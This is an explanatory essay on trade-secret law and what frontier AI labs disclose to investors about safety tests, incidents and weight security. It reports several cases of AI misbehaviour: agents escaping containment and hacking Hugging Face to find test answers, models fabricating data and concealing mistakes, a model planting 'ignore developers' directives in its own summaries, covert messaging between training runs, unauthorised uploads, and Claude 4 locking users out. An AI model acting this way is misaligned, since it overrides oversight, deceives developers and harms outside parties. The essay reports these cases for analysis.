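# Trade secrets and what AI labs tell investors about safety

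## What investors want to know and what labs keep secret

Frontier AI companies, usually called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely with outside money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported a $122 billion private fundraising round in March 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a comparable sum in November, when it first sold shares to the public.

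Investors want to know how dangerous a lab's models may be, what the models have already done wrong and how well the lab guards them. Labs keep detailed records on all of this. They usually say they don't share them because the details would help competitors or attackers, and because a large group of investors can't keep a secret. Much of the dispute is about the term "trade secret", which has a fairly exact meaning in US law that doesn't cover everything a lab would rather keep to itself.

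### Test results, incident records and security details

"Safety information" covers a lab's test results, incident records and security details. Each can affect the value of an investor's stake in a different way.

Investors have a financial reason to want a lab's safety test results. Before releasing a model, a lab checks whether it can do things like help an amateur make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4, now long out of date, might be able to do that, and it became the first Anthropic model to trigger a stricter set of safeguards under the company's own policy, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe.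 *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic has also told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. Together, Anthropic's two statements imply that a bad test result would delay a model and reduce sales.

A falsely good test result is worse than a falsely bad one, because the damage comes after release. Anthropic concedes that it may fail to spot capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A careful investor therefore wants to know how the lab ran the test as well as the score. The lab may be reluctant to disclose this, since the method is the part a rival could most easily copy.

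OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents were looking for the answers to a test and used previously unknown software flaws to escape the networks meant to contain them. A full internal incident record for an event like this would contain the agents' logs, the time staff noticed and whatever the company changed afterwards.

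The incident did financial damage. OpenAI had been on track to list its shares in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing after the incident, and in November California sued the company over it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors who had hoped to sell their OpenAI shares on the open market that year could not. Anthropic warned its own investors that a serious incident at any lab could bring a backlash against all of them, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have good reason to want OpenAI's incident log, but they have no obvious way to get it.

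Security details mostly concern the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. An invented example is a memo that lists which employees can access the weights, which machines hold them and how much outgoing data sets off an alarm. Anthropic counts state-sponsored hackers and people who might take a job there under a false identity among the threats to its proprietary data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

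Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $9 billion between January and June 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some of that money went into producing model weights, which a thief could copy as a file. The effect of a theft on the share price is hard to guess, because a stolen model loses its edge as newer ones replace it. But an investor who knows nothing about how the lab protects its weights can't estimate the risk at all.

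### What makes something a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue in US federal courts. It relies on the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), which defines a trade secret more narrowly than ordinary speech, where the term means anything a company won't tell you.

The first element is the type of information. It covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information in any form, which excludes almost nothing. Test reports, incident logs and security plans all meet this element.

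The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, such as passwords, access lists, and confidentiality agreements.

The last and most demanding element is that the information must have "independent economic value" because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016 the text referred to "the public" instead of these people. Under the current wording, a testing trick that every rival lab already knows would fail the definition, even if no one outside the industry had heard of it. Proper means include reverse engineering and working out the information independently. If a competitor can put the same questions to a released model and get the same score in an afternoon, the score looks like a poor candidate for protection, though the score of an unreleased model is a better one.

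It has been fairly clear that safety data can be a trade secret since 1984, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency. It objected when the agency proposed to publish some of the data and use them to judge competitors' applications. Both sides agreed that much of the material contained or related to trade secrets, so the Court did not have to decide this. It held that the data were property under the Constitution to the extent that state law recognised them as trade secrets, and that the property's value came from the competitive advantage Monsanto had through exclusive access.

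That reasoning protects some safety information much better than the rest. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details than for general summaries, because a competitor can copy the details. In his example, a lab could admit that it filters its training data without revealing a novel way of filtering it. The same should hold for safety tests. A rival would learn very little from the statement "The model crossed our threshold for biological weapons", but more from the test questions and the techniques used to elicit the answers.

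People outside the lab can't easily check which side of that line a document falls on, so investors usually have to take the lab's word when it calls something a trade secret. Kilic (2024) complains in *Into Uncharted Waters* that trade-secret claims have become easier to make and harder to dispute.

### How a secret survives being shared

A company can tell a trade secret to outsiders and still own it if the outsiders have a duty to keep it confidential. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses the secret to people with no such duty loses the property right.

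The standard way to create the obligation is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises to keep the information confidential. The NDA is evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, and it gives the recipient a duty of secrecy. A recipient who knowingly passes the secret on, or uses it without consent, commits what the Act calls misappropriation, and the owner can sue. A lab can therefore show a fund its test methods under an NDA and keep them as a trade secret.

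A company that shares a trade secret without a confidentiality agreement risks losing legal protection for it. In the 2015 *Madison Oslin* case, a federal court in Maryland refused protection partly because the company had shown its claimed secrets to current and prospective customers without such an agreement, according to Fish & Richardson's *Avoiding Trade Secret Losses* (2020). The software company Turret Labs lost another case because it had not alleged that its customer, or the customer's own customers, had to keep the software's workings confidential (LexBlog, 2022). The customer's customers are especially relevant here because investors have investors of their own.

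A Texas appeals court found that a company kept its trade secret protection even though it had shown the secret to prospective investors who had signed nothing, as JD Supra reported. In 2026, a federal judge in California left a similar question for trial, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026). Neuron Space, a satellite communications company, had put photographs of its equipment into pitch decks for venture investors. The decks were marked "Confidential & Proprietary", but there were no NDAs. One expert testified that venture capitalists don't pass such decks around because it would ruin their credibility, while the other side's expert testified that they generally don't treat the decks as confidential at all. Under the same ruling, a recipient who gives a secret document to a third party without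 the owner's permission commits misappropriation, even if the third party has signed an NDA.

NDAs also have weaknesses. Many expire after a fixed number of years, and the law firm Brooks Kushman points out that some courts have held that trade secret protection can end when the NDA does. A lawsuit over a breach may win damages, but competitors who learned the secret will still know it.

### Valuable, embarrassing or dangerous

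A lab may want to keep information secret because it is valuable, because it is embarrassing or because it would help someone do harm. Trade-secret law is intended only for the first case.

The *Neuron Space* ruling suggests that merely embarrassing information may not qualify as a trade secret. The court rejected one claimed secret, photographs of the outside of a telescope, because the design was already well known and the pictures would hardly help a competitor design anything. If a lab mistakenly left its monitoring of agents switched off for three weeks, that fact would not help a rival build a better model either. The lab could argue that the secret still has economic value because a rival could use it to win customers. The statute can arguably be read that way, but that reading would let companies claim every scandal as property, and it fits poorly with *Monsanto*, where the value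 lay in the competitive edge that the data themselves provided.

Whether information is dangerous to publish is a separate question from whether it is a trade secret. The Federation of American Scientists hosts a comparison of trade secrets with classified government information, in which businesses protect their profits from competitors and governments protect national security from enemies. Some of what labs know resembles classified information. Suppose two labs both know a prompt that gets weapons instructions out of their models. Neither has an edge over the other, so the prompt may not be a trade secret, but publishing it would still be reckless. By contrast, a cheaper way to run safety tests could be worth a lot to a rival and harmless to everyone else.

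A single incident report can include an unpatched software flaw that is dangerous to reveal, a new detection method that is commercially valuable, and an email that is just embarrassing because it shows a manager ignoring the first alarm. If a lab withholds the whole report as a "trade secret", that reason applies only to the detection method.

### Who the investors are

Private labs raise money in rounds, each funded by a group of investors called a syndicate. Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025 had a typical mix of investors. The investment firm ICONIQ led it, with the asset manager Fidelity and the venture firm Lightspeed as co-leads, and the other participants included a Canadian teachers' pension plan and the state investment funds of Singapore (GIC) and Qatar (the Qatar Investment Authority), according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. Anthropic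 (2025) credited its growth partly to its "focus on safety" when it announced the round. When a company uses safety to explain its growth, investors can fairly ask for evidence.

Venture funds back young companies and hope to sell their stakes later at a profit, so early news of a failed test or an incident is clearly useful to them. A sovereign fund has a similar financial interest, but a government owns it, which matters if a lab shares a document that describes how to access the model weights.

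Cloud and chip companies are the most unusual recipients because they also sell the labs computing power or the chips behind it, and the big cloud providers build competing models. Amazon and Google held stakes in Anthropic before it listed, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists Microsoft and Nvidia among OpenAI's backers. Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and rival, which makes it the clearest case of an investor that could use a leaked test method, though as a supplier it may already know something about how Anthropic's computing is set up.

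Anyone can be a public shareholder, and many never choose to buy a particular company because they invest through funds that track stock indexes. The analytics firm Intropic expected that by the end of 2026 these funds would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### Private and listed labs in December 2026

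Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to Khaleej Times, the offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record, and a private placement at the same price raised another $26 billion, for a total of $107.3 billion. A small part of the $81.3 billion went to the founders, who sold about 23 million of the shares. The buyers in the private placement were all chip and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

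OpenAI remains private. According to The Paypers (2026), it was seeking funding in the autumn at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and could list as early as 2027. Two other labs are part of listed companies. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed in June. Google's AI work belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly for two decades.

A private lab can choose which investors see confidential information. It can have every member of a syndicate sign an NDA, show a lead investor more than a sovereign fund, and show a chip company nothing. It loses this control when it lists its shares, because it can't ask everyone who buys one to sign anything. OpenAI employees and foreign intelligence officers can buy Anthropic stock. Anything Anthropic tells all its shareholders also reaches those buyers, and under the rule in *Monsanto* the information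 then stops being a trade secret.

A company's prospectus can leak even while its filing is confidential. In late September, Reuters had reviewed Anthropic's prospectus and was reporting its contents while it was still not public.

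## The labs' reasons for confidentiality, tested one by one

The labs' arguments about competitors and attackers are much stronger for some documents than for others. Labs also want to avoid the lawsuits and bad headlines that some of the information would bring, a motive they mention less often.

### What a rival could learn

AI companies rely on secrecy partly because they have few other ways to protect their work. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack. Patents suit specific inventions better than the gradual gains in data selection, management and know-how that drive most progress in AI. Trade-secret law covers all of these, but only while they stay secret. A drug company can publish a patented formula and keep its patent rights, but a lab that publishes its training methods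 loses trade-secret protection for them.

xAI made an unusually detailed version of the competitive argument in January 2026, when it asked a court to block a California law on training data. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that if it named its data sources, competitors would "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". The size of its datasets would help them find gaps in their own, and its cleaning methods would tell them which data xAI considers most useful. xAI used legal data as an example. Many developers take rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, might end up with a better legal model. A rival that learned of this could presumably do the same within days.

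Some safety information may qualify as a trade secret. To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation. A good elicitation technique can also make a model more useful to paying customers. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses a similar case in which an engineer leaves a lab knowing which prompts most efficiently draw out its model's abilities, and uses them at a competitor. The firm concludes that the method may be a trade secret even if the engineer takes no weights or data.

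Capability results lose their value to rivals sooner. If a lab discloses that an unreleased model can find software flaws without help, rivals learn that this is possible and roughly what product to expect. Once the model is on sale, they can test it themselves. Rivals already study each other's products on a large scale. According to Beck Reed Riden, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Labs are right that competitors will copy what they can, but these competitors used the products themselves, so keeping a safety report secret would not have stopped them.

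Failure data can also save a rival money by showing which approaches aren't worth trying. Some evidence for this comes from self-driving car companies. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues studied why these companies share so little crash data and found that some treat their safety knowledge as a competitive edge. A lab that had worked out which training methods lead a model to hide its mistakes might treat that knowledge the same way.

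But the labs' own statements weaken the argument for keeping other kinds of test information confidential. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting sensitive intellectual property. It gives training data and model weights as examples of such property, but not test results. It also wants the industry to standardise its methods and develop shared evaluation frameworks, which would make little sense if every lab's tests gave it a major advantage. Perhaps labs would share their ordinary tests and keep the best ones. The Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a test fully if it relies on sensitive company property.

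xAI went further in its court filing. It contrasted its secret datasets with the test results it already publishes, including whether its models show political bias and how they respond when someone asks them for a wrong answer. It called these results useful to consumers. A company that publishes its good results to win customers can't easily claim that results in general are too valuable to share.

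Competitors can also hire the people who know the secrets. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal source code and other confidential information. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case for the second time, ruling that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A rival that wants a lab's test methods may find it easier to recruit a tester than to obtain an investor's documents.

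### What an attacker could learn

The security argument doesn't depend on trade-secret law. The Frontier Model Forum makes the argument briefly, warning that detailed documentation of safeguards "could enable exploitation".

Someone who knows exactly which terms trigger a filter on nerve agent questions can phrase a question to avoid them. The Forum mentions that expert testers may try alternative notations for chemical compounds, and its members evidently thought this safe to publish. A list of the notations that get past a particular model would be riskier to publish. The Forum also says that training a model to refuse harmful requests often changes it only superficially, leaving the harmful capabilities accessible. If the labs' own industry body can publish that, a lab can probably admit to a general weakness without causing a disaster.

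Hazardous test content is the clearest case for secrecy. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs difficult questions and correct answers, and the answers amount to instructions. They remain dangerous after the lab retires the model. Investors have little use for them except to check that the test was serious.

Details of an unpatched flaw are dangerous mainly until the flaw is fixed. The software industry usually handles such flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker fixes the flaw, and the details come out later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software. Applied to a lab's own incidents, the same approach would justify a delay until the fix and not much more. But labs can't always fix a model as cleanly as a piece of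 software. A prompt that one lab has blocked may still work with slightly different wording, or on a competitor's model.

Security engineers have long held that a good defence should still protect a system when the attacker knows how it works. Many AI safeguards don't meet that standard, which gives labs a real reason to keep the details confidential for now, but also gives investors a reason to worry.

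Even a summary can sometimes help an attacker. Musser points out that high-level information about how a lab collects its data can allow "data poisoning", in which someone plants manipulated material online for the next model to learn from. Hattingh cites the same risk as a reason to disclose data sources, because outsiders need to know them to judge how exposed a model is. Musser's worry seems more serious for unusual sources than for popular websites, which an attacker can guess a lab uses without any disclosure.

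### Lawsuits and bad publicity

Labs have good reason to expect trouble when they are candid. In the system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks published at its release, Anthropic disclosed that in some tests the model had locked users out of computer systems, or emailed the media and the police about what it took to be wrongdoing. Anthropic presented this as a concern, but a lot of the press coverage was hostile, and a lab that had never run the test would have avoided it.

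Defenders of secrecy can reasonably argue that engineers may write more honest incident reports if they don't expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read them, and that a company that suffers for every frank finding may stop looking for problems. But those incentives don't make a report a trade secret. The argument is also a strange one to make to investors, who will bear part of the cost of any lawsuit and so have more reason to want to know what a document contains if it would cause one.

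It's hard to show that embarrassment is the real reason in a particular case, because a lab can nearly always offer another one. OpenAI's "wiki incident", a case of model misbehaviour that came to light in 2026, is suggestive. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI's explanation was that the attack had security consequences for another company, whereas the wiki incident had looked like a research finding. That may be true, but it isn't a claim about keeping information from rivals or attackers.

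### Which harms apply to which information

The table below applies the competitive and security arguments to each kind of safety information. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this information loses its value, so the timing entries are rough estimates.

| Information | Who gains | What they could do | When it goes stale | Does a less detailed version remove the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
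| Test results | Rival labs | Copy elicitation methods; plan around an unreleased model | Scores: mostly at release. Methods: when rivals work them out, perhaps after a year or so | Yes for methods. Before release, even a one-line result can reveal what is coming |
| Test results | People who want to misuse a model | Reuse hazardous answers and prompts that beat the safeguards | Prompts: when the lab blocks them. Weapons content: possibly never | Yes, if the lab leaves out the questions, answers and prompts |
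| Incident records | Rival labs | Avoid the same mistake; copy a detection method; win over worried customers | Months, as models and methods change | Yes for methods. The embarrassment remains, but it isn't a trade secret |
| Incident records | Attackers | Use an unpatched flaw; learn what the monitoring missed | Usually when the lab fixes the problem | Mostly, especially after the fix |
| Security details | Rival labs | Save some engineering work | Slowly | Yes |
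| Security details | Criminals and state-backed hackers | Plan a theft of the weights | When the lab changes its defences, which may take years | Mostly, though admitting a specific gap could attract attackers |

In most of these cases, a lab can avoid most of the harm by disclosing less detail. A plan of the systems that hold the weights should stay secret from nearly everyone, but a lab can usually say whether an outside team has tried to break in, and how recently, without helping a thief. The hardest case is an unreleased model, because the conclusion itself is the valuable information. Even then, the reason for secrecy ends when the model launches, so a lab that withholds a result in March because of a June launch has no competitive reason to withhold it in July.

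Less detail also makes a lab's safety claims harder for investors to judge. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when outsiders repeat a lab's tests, they often find errors in how the lab ran them, biases in the scoring, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. These problems wouldn't show in a summary, so an investor who reads that a model stayed below a danger threshold can't tell whether the model was safe or the test was bad.

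### xAI's suit over training-data summaries

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), the law that xAI wanted to block, has produced the main court test so far of whether disclosure would destroy an AI company's secrets. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the data's sources, its approximate size and how the developer cleaned it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since the start of 2022. Hattingh notes that it has no exception for trade secrets.

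xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a limited summary that, by its own account, gave away no secrets, but it said California might demand more. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without going to court, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out.

xAI's trade-secret claim rested on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Since *Monsanto*, trade secrets have counted as property under this clause. xAI argued that the law was a "per se" taking, meaning an outright seizure. The whole value of a trade secret lies in the right to keep others out, and forced publication ends that right. As a fallback, it argued that the law was a "regulatory" taking, meaning a rule so burdensome that it amounts to a seizure. To decide that question, courts look at the economic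 damage, at whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the property when it invested, and at the character of the government's action.

Hattingh doubted the per se claim before the court ruled. He knew of nobody who had won such a claim over a trade secret, and he pointed out that California could present disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state. That defence is weaker for models that companies released before the law existed.

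The most helpful precedent for xAI is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. According to Musser, it is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication completely destroyed the property, while the other applied the test for regulatory takings.

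On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have suspended California's AI training data law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any trade secret of its own. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter. But it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

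A company that claims a trade secret must describe it to prove that it exists, but courts can keep sensitive filings confidential. xAI itself cited a case against OpenAI in which the court had issued an order protecting information about training data.

xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Bernal found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning. Bernal did not rule that the law is constitutional.

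xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At a hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The free-speech argument has the widest reach. Transformer warns in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that if xAI wins on that point, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, while a win on trade secrets would probably do less damage to other AI transparency laws.

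The March ruling doesn't settle much about detailed safety records. Bernal found that xAI had failed to show a threat from high-level summaries of training data. He had no reason to consider a file of elicitation prompts or a log of how a model escaped its test environment, either of which could easily contain real secrets. Musser expects governments to eventually demand details specific enough to threaten trade secrets, even if AB 2013 does not. He adds that governments might be able to defend rules on safety testing in particular, because courts have traditionally given states more freedom to protect public health and respond to emergencies.

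The Takings Clause also restricts only governments. It does not protect a lab from an investor who refuses to invest without seeing a test report, because the lab can decline the money.

Investors can still use the judge's approach. When a lab says that a document would help competitors, investors can ask what it contains that competitors don't already know and how they would use it. Investors can also ask why the lab needs to withhold something that other labs publish.

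### OpenAI's six incidents

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved, along with a process for reporting future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the incidents in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. One model searched public code for leaked API keys, which give software access to online services, and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the earnings data it was looking for, it made the data up. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. An unreleased model from the Astra family kept summaries of its own work and inserted directions in them to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

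In the other cases, models used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate, and uploaded files to public websites. One group of agents did this despite instructions to use only local files.

The incidents are useful to an investor because they show that the models sometimes deceived their developers and that OpenAI's barriers between training runs had holes. A competitor might pick up a few hints about how OpenAI trains its models, but it's hard to see what else a rival or a hacker would gain, since the descriptions leave out the logs, the exact prompts and the detection methods. OpenAI's decision to publish these descriptions is fairly good evidence that a lab can release much of its incident information without serious harm, at least in the company's own judgement.

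Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because OpenAI had lacked adequate security controls to catch this kind of behaviour and because its models had improved faster than it expected. That admission may be more useful to an investor than any of the technical details, and it reveals no secret method.

Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons, or because of responsible-disclosure obligations.

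These targets are ambitious compared with what came before. The public heard about the October 2025 and January 2026 uploads roughly eleven and eight months after they happened, though OpenAI may not have noticed them immediately. The targets also set no firm deadline for the hardest cases, which count as larger investigations. An incident like the Hugging Face attack, which involved another company and was complicated to investigate, would almost certainly be one of these.

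OpenAI could meet every target and still take months if its deadlines run from when reviewers have sorted a case, rather than from when an employee flags it. Chen said the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web had already objected to a similar claim by OpenAI, because the company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. However, those reports go to regulators, so they are of little use to investors.

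The biggest limitation is that OpenAI chose the cases. The six incidents could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Investors therefore can't use the list to estimate how often the models misbehave, or to compare OpenAI with a lab that has published nothing, which may just have worse monitoring.

Employees who think OpenAI should publish a case can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. If Reuters is right, the wiki incident stalled at that level. An employee who loses the appeal can't simply tell an investor, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. The process would be more convincing if someone outside the company could see the cases OpenAI decided not to publish.

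### Safety research that stays inside the labs

Labs also keep some of their safety research internal. Unlike incident records or test results, this research includes general methods for making models safer or catching them when they misbehave. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. Anthropic researchers have said informally that they have more freedom to publish, and that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work involved.

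These accounts make it fairly clear that labs hold some research back, but the reasons are much less clear. Writing a paper takes time and many results are too minor to bother with, which may well explain most of the unpublished work. The evidence comes largely from a few current and former employees, whose knowledge may be out of date, and none of it shows how much important research the labs have withheld.

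The competitive argument has force here because safety research can also improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, began as a safety technique and helped make chatbots commercially successful. Methods for supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check could also improve products. A lab that shares such a method may help its rivals build better ones.

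Keeping a safety method secret can protect a lab's lead, but it can also hurt the lab's own shareholders. If the method would have prevented a serious incident at a competitor, those shareholders are exposed to the industry-wide backlash that Anthropic has warned about.

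## How information leaks through investors and how labs limit it

Labs also argue that investors as a group can't keep a secret. Even if every investor has a good reason to read a safety document, each copy makes a leak more likely.

The big labs have unusually many investors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), Anthropic raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors before it listed, and OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its listing, when one venture firm owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board. A company in that position could confide in a few people it knew well.

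### One memo's route through a funding round

Suppose a private lab writes a ten-page memo for its next funding round. The memo covers how the lab tested whether its newest model could help with biological weapons, an incident in which an agent escaped its test environment, and how the lab guards the model's weights.

The lab sends the memo to a partner at the lead investor. That partner can't approve a billion-dollar investment alone, so the other partners and the analysts who write the recommendation read it too. Probably none of them can judge a biological weapons test, so the firm hires a technical adviser. Few people have the right expertise, and many of them have worked for a lab or would like to. The memo could first reach a rival through this adviser, even if the adviser doesn't intend to leak it, because someone who joins another lab a year later will still remember a clever test.

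Each co-investor then shares the memo with its own readers and outside advisers. If 30 firms join the round and each has five readers and two outside advisers, 210 people have seen the memo. Some of the firms may be sovereign funds, through which a foreign government could get it. A sovereign fund may well keep its deal papers away from the rest of the state, but the lab can't check whether it does.

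Pooled investment vehicles can pass information to people the lab may never have met. In 2024 the venture firm Menlo Ventures combined many small investors in a $750 million fund to buy Anthropic shares, and Thrive Capital set up a similar vehicle for OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The manager of such a vehicle has to tell its members something about what they are buying. Other investors buy shares from employees or early backers. These buyers usually have no right to the lab's documents, but a seller who wants a good price has a motive to describe what is in them.

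The venture funds' own backers, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families, are at the end of the chain and get regular letters about how their money is doing. By then the ten pages have probably shrunk to something like "the company had a containment problem in March and has fixed it". That sentence wouldn't help a rival copy a test, but a reporter would be eager to have it. So the risk of technical theft is greatest near the start of the chain, where people hold the full text, and the risk of a news story grows as more people hear the short version.

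Much of this sharing is legal. Venture investment contracts commonly let an investor share confidential information with its lawyers, advisers and partners, as long as the investor tells them to keep it confidential.

### How the risk grows with the number of readers

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the memo, the chance that all n recipients keep it secret is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 5 recipients, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200.

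The 1% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. The formula also relies on two assumptions that are clearly false.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but all the recipients may read the memo on the same website. If a break-in at that website were the only way the memo could escape, and had a 1% chance of happening, the risk would be 1% whether 5 people or 200 had access. Recipients also influence each other. Someone on a list of 200 has less reason to fear quick suspicion than someone on a list of five, so the individual risk probably rises as the list gets longer. This makes a short list even more attractive than the formula suggests.

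The formula also assumes that every recipient is equally likely to leak. Suppose 45 of 50 recipients each have a 0.2% chance of leaking, and the other five each have an 8.2% chance. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 40%. But if the lab removes the five risky recipients, the chance falls to about 9%, even though 45 people still have the memo. A lab that can identify the risky recipients reduces its risk far more by leaving them out than by trimming the list at random.

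Labs should also compare the added risk with the risk they already run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 200 of them could open a safety file and the same 1% applied to each, the chance of a leak would already be 87%, and five outside readers would raise it by less than one percentage point. Employees may well be more trustworthy than investors, since the lab can screen and fire them. Still, the risk of investor leaks is a much weaker argument against sharing a document that many employees can already read.

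### Investors with stakes in several labs

Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, partly because companies sometimes share proprietary information with their investors. That custom has mostly ended in AI. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) counted about 90 firms with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, or about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. By September the count was at least 95. Both numbers come from PitchBook, a database of private investments. WIRED thought its count was probably too low because the list of OpenAI's investors omitted at least a couple of known ones, including Amazon.

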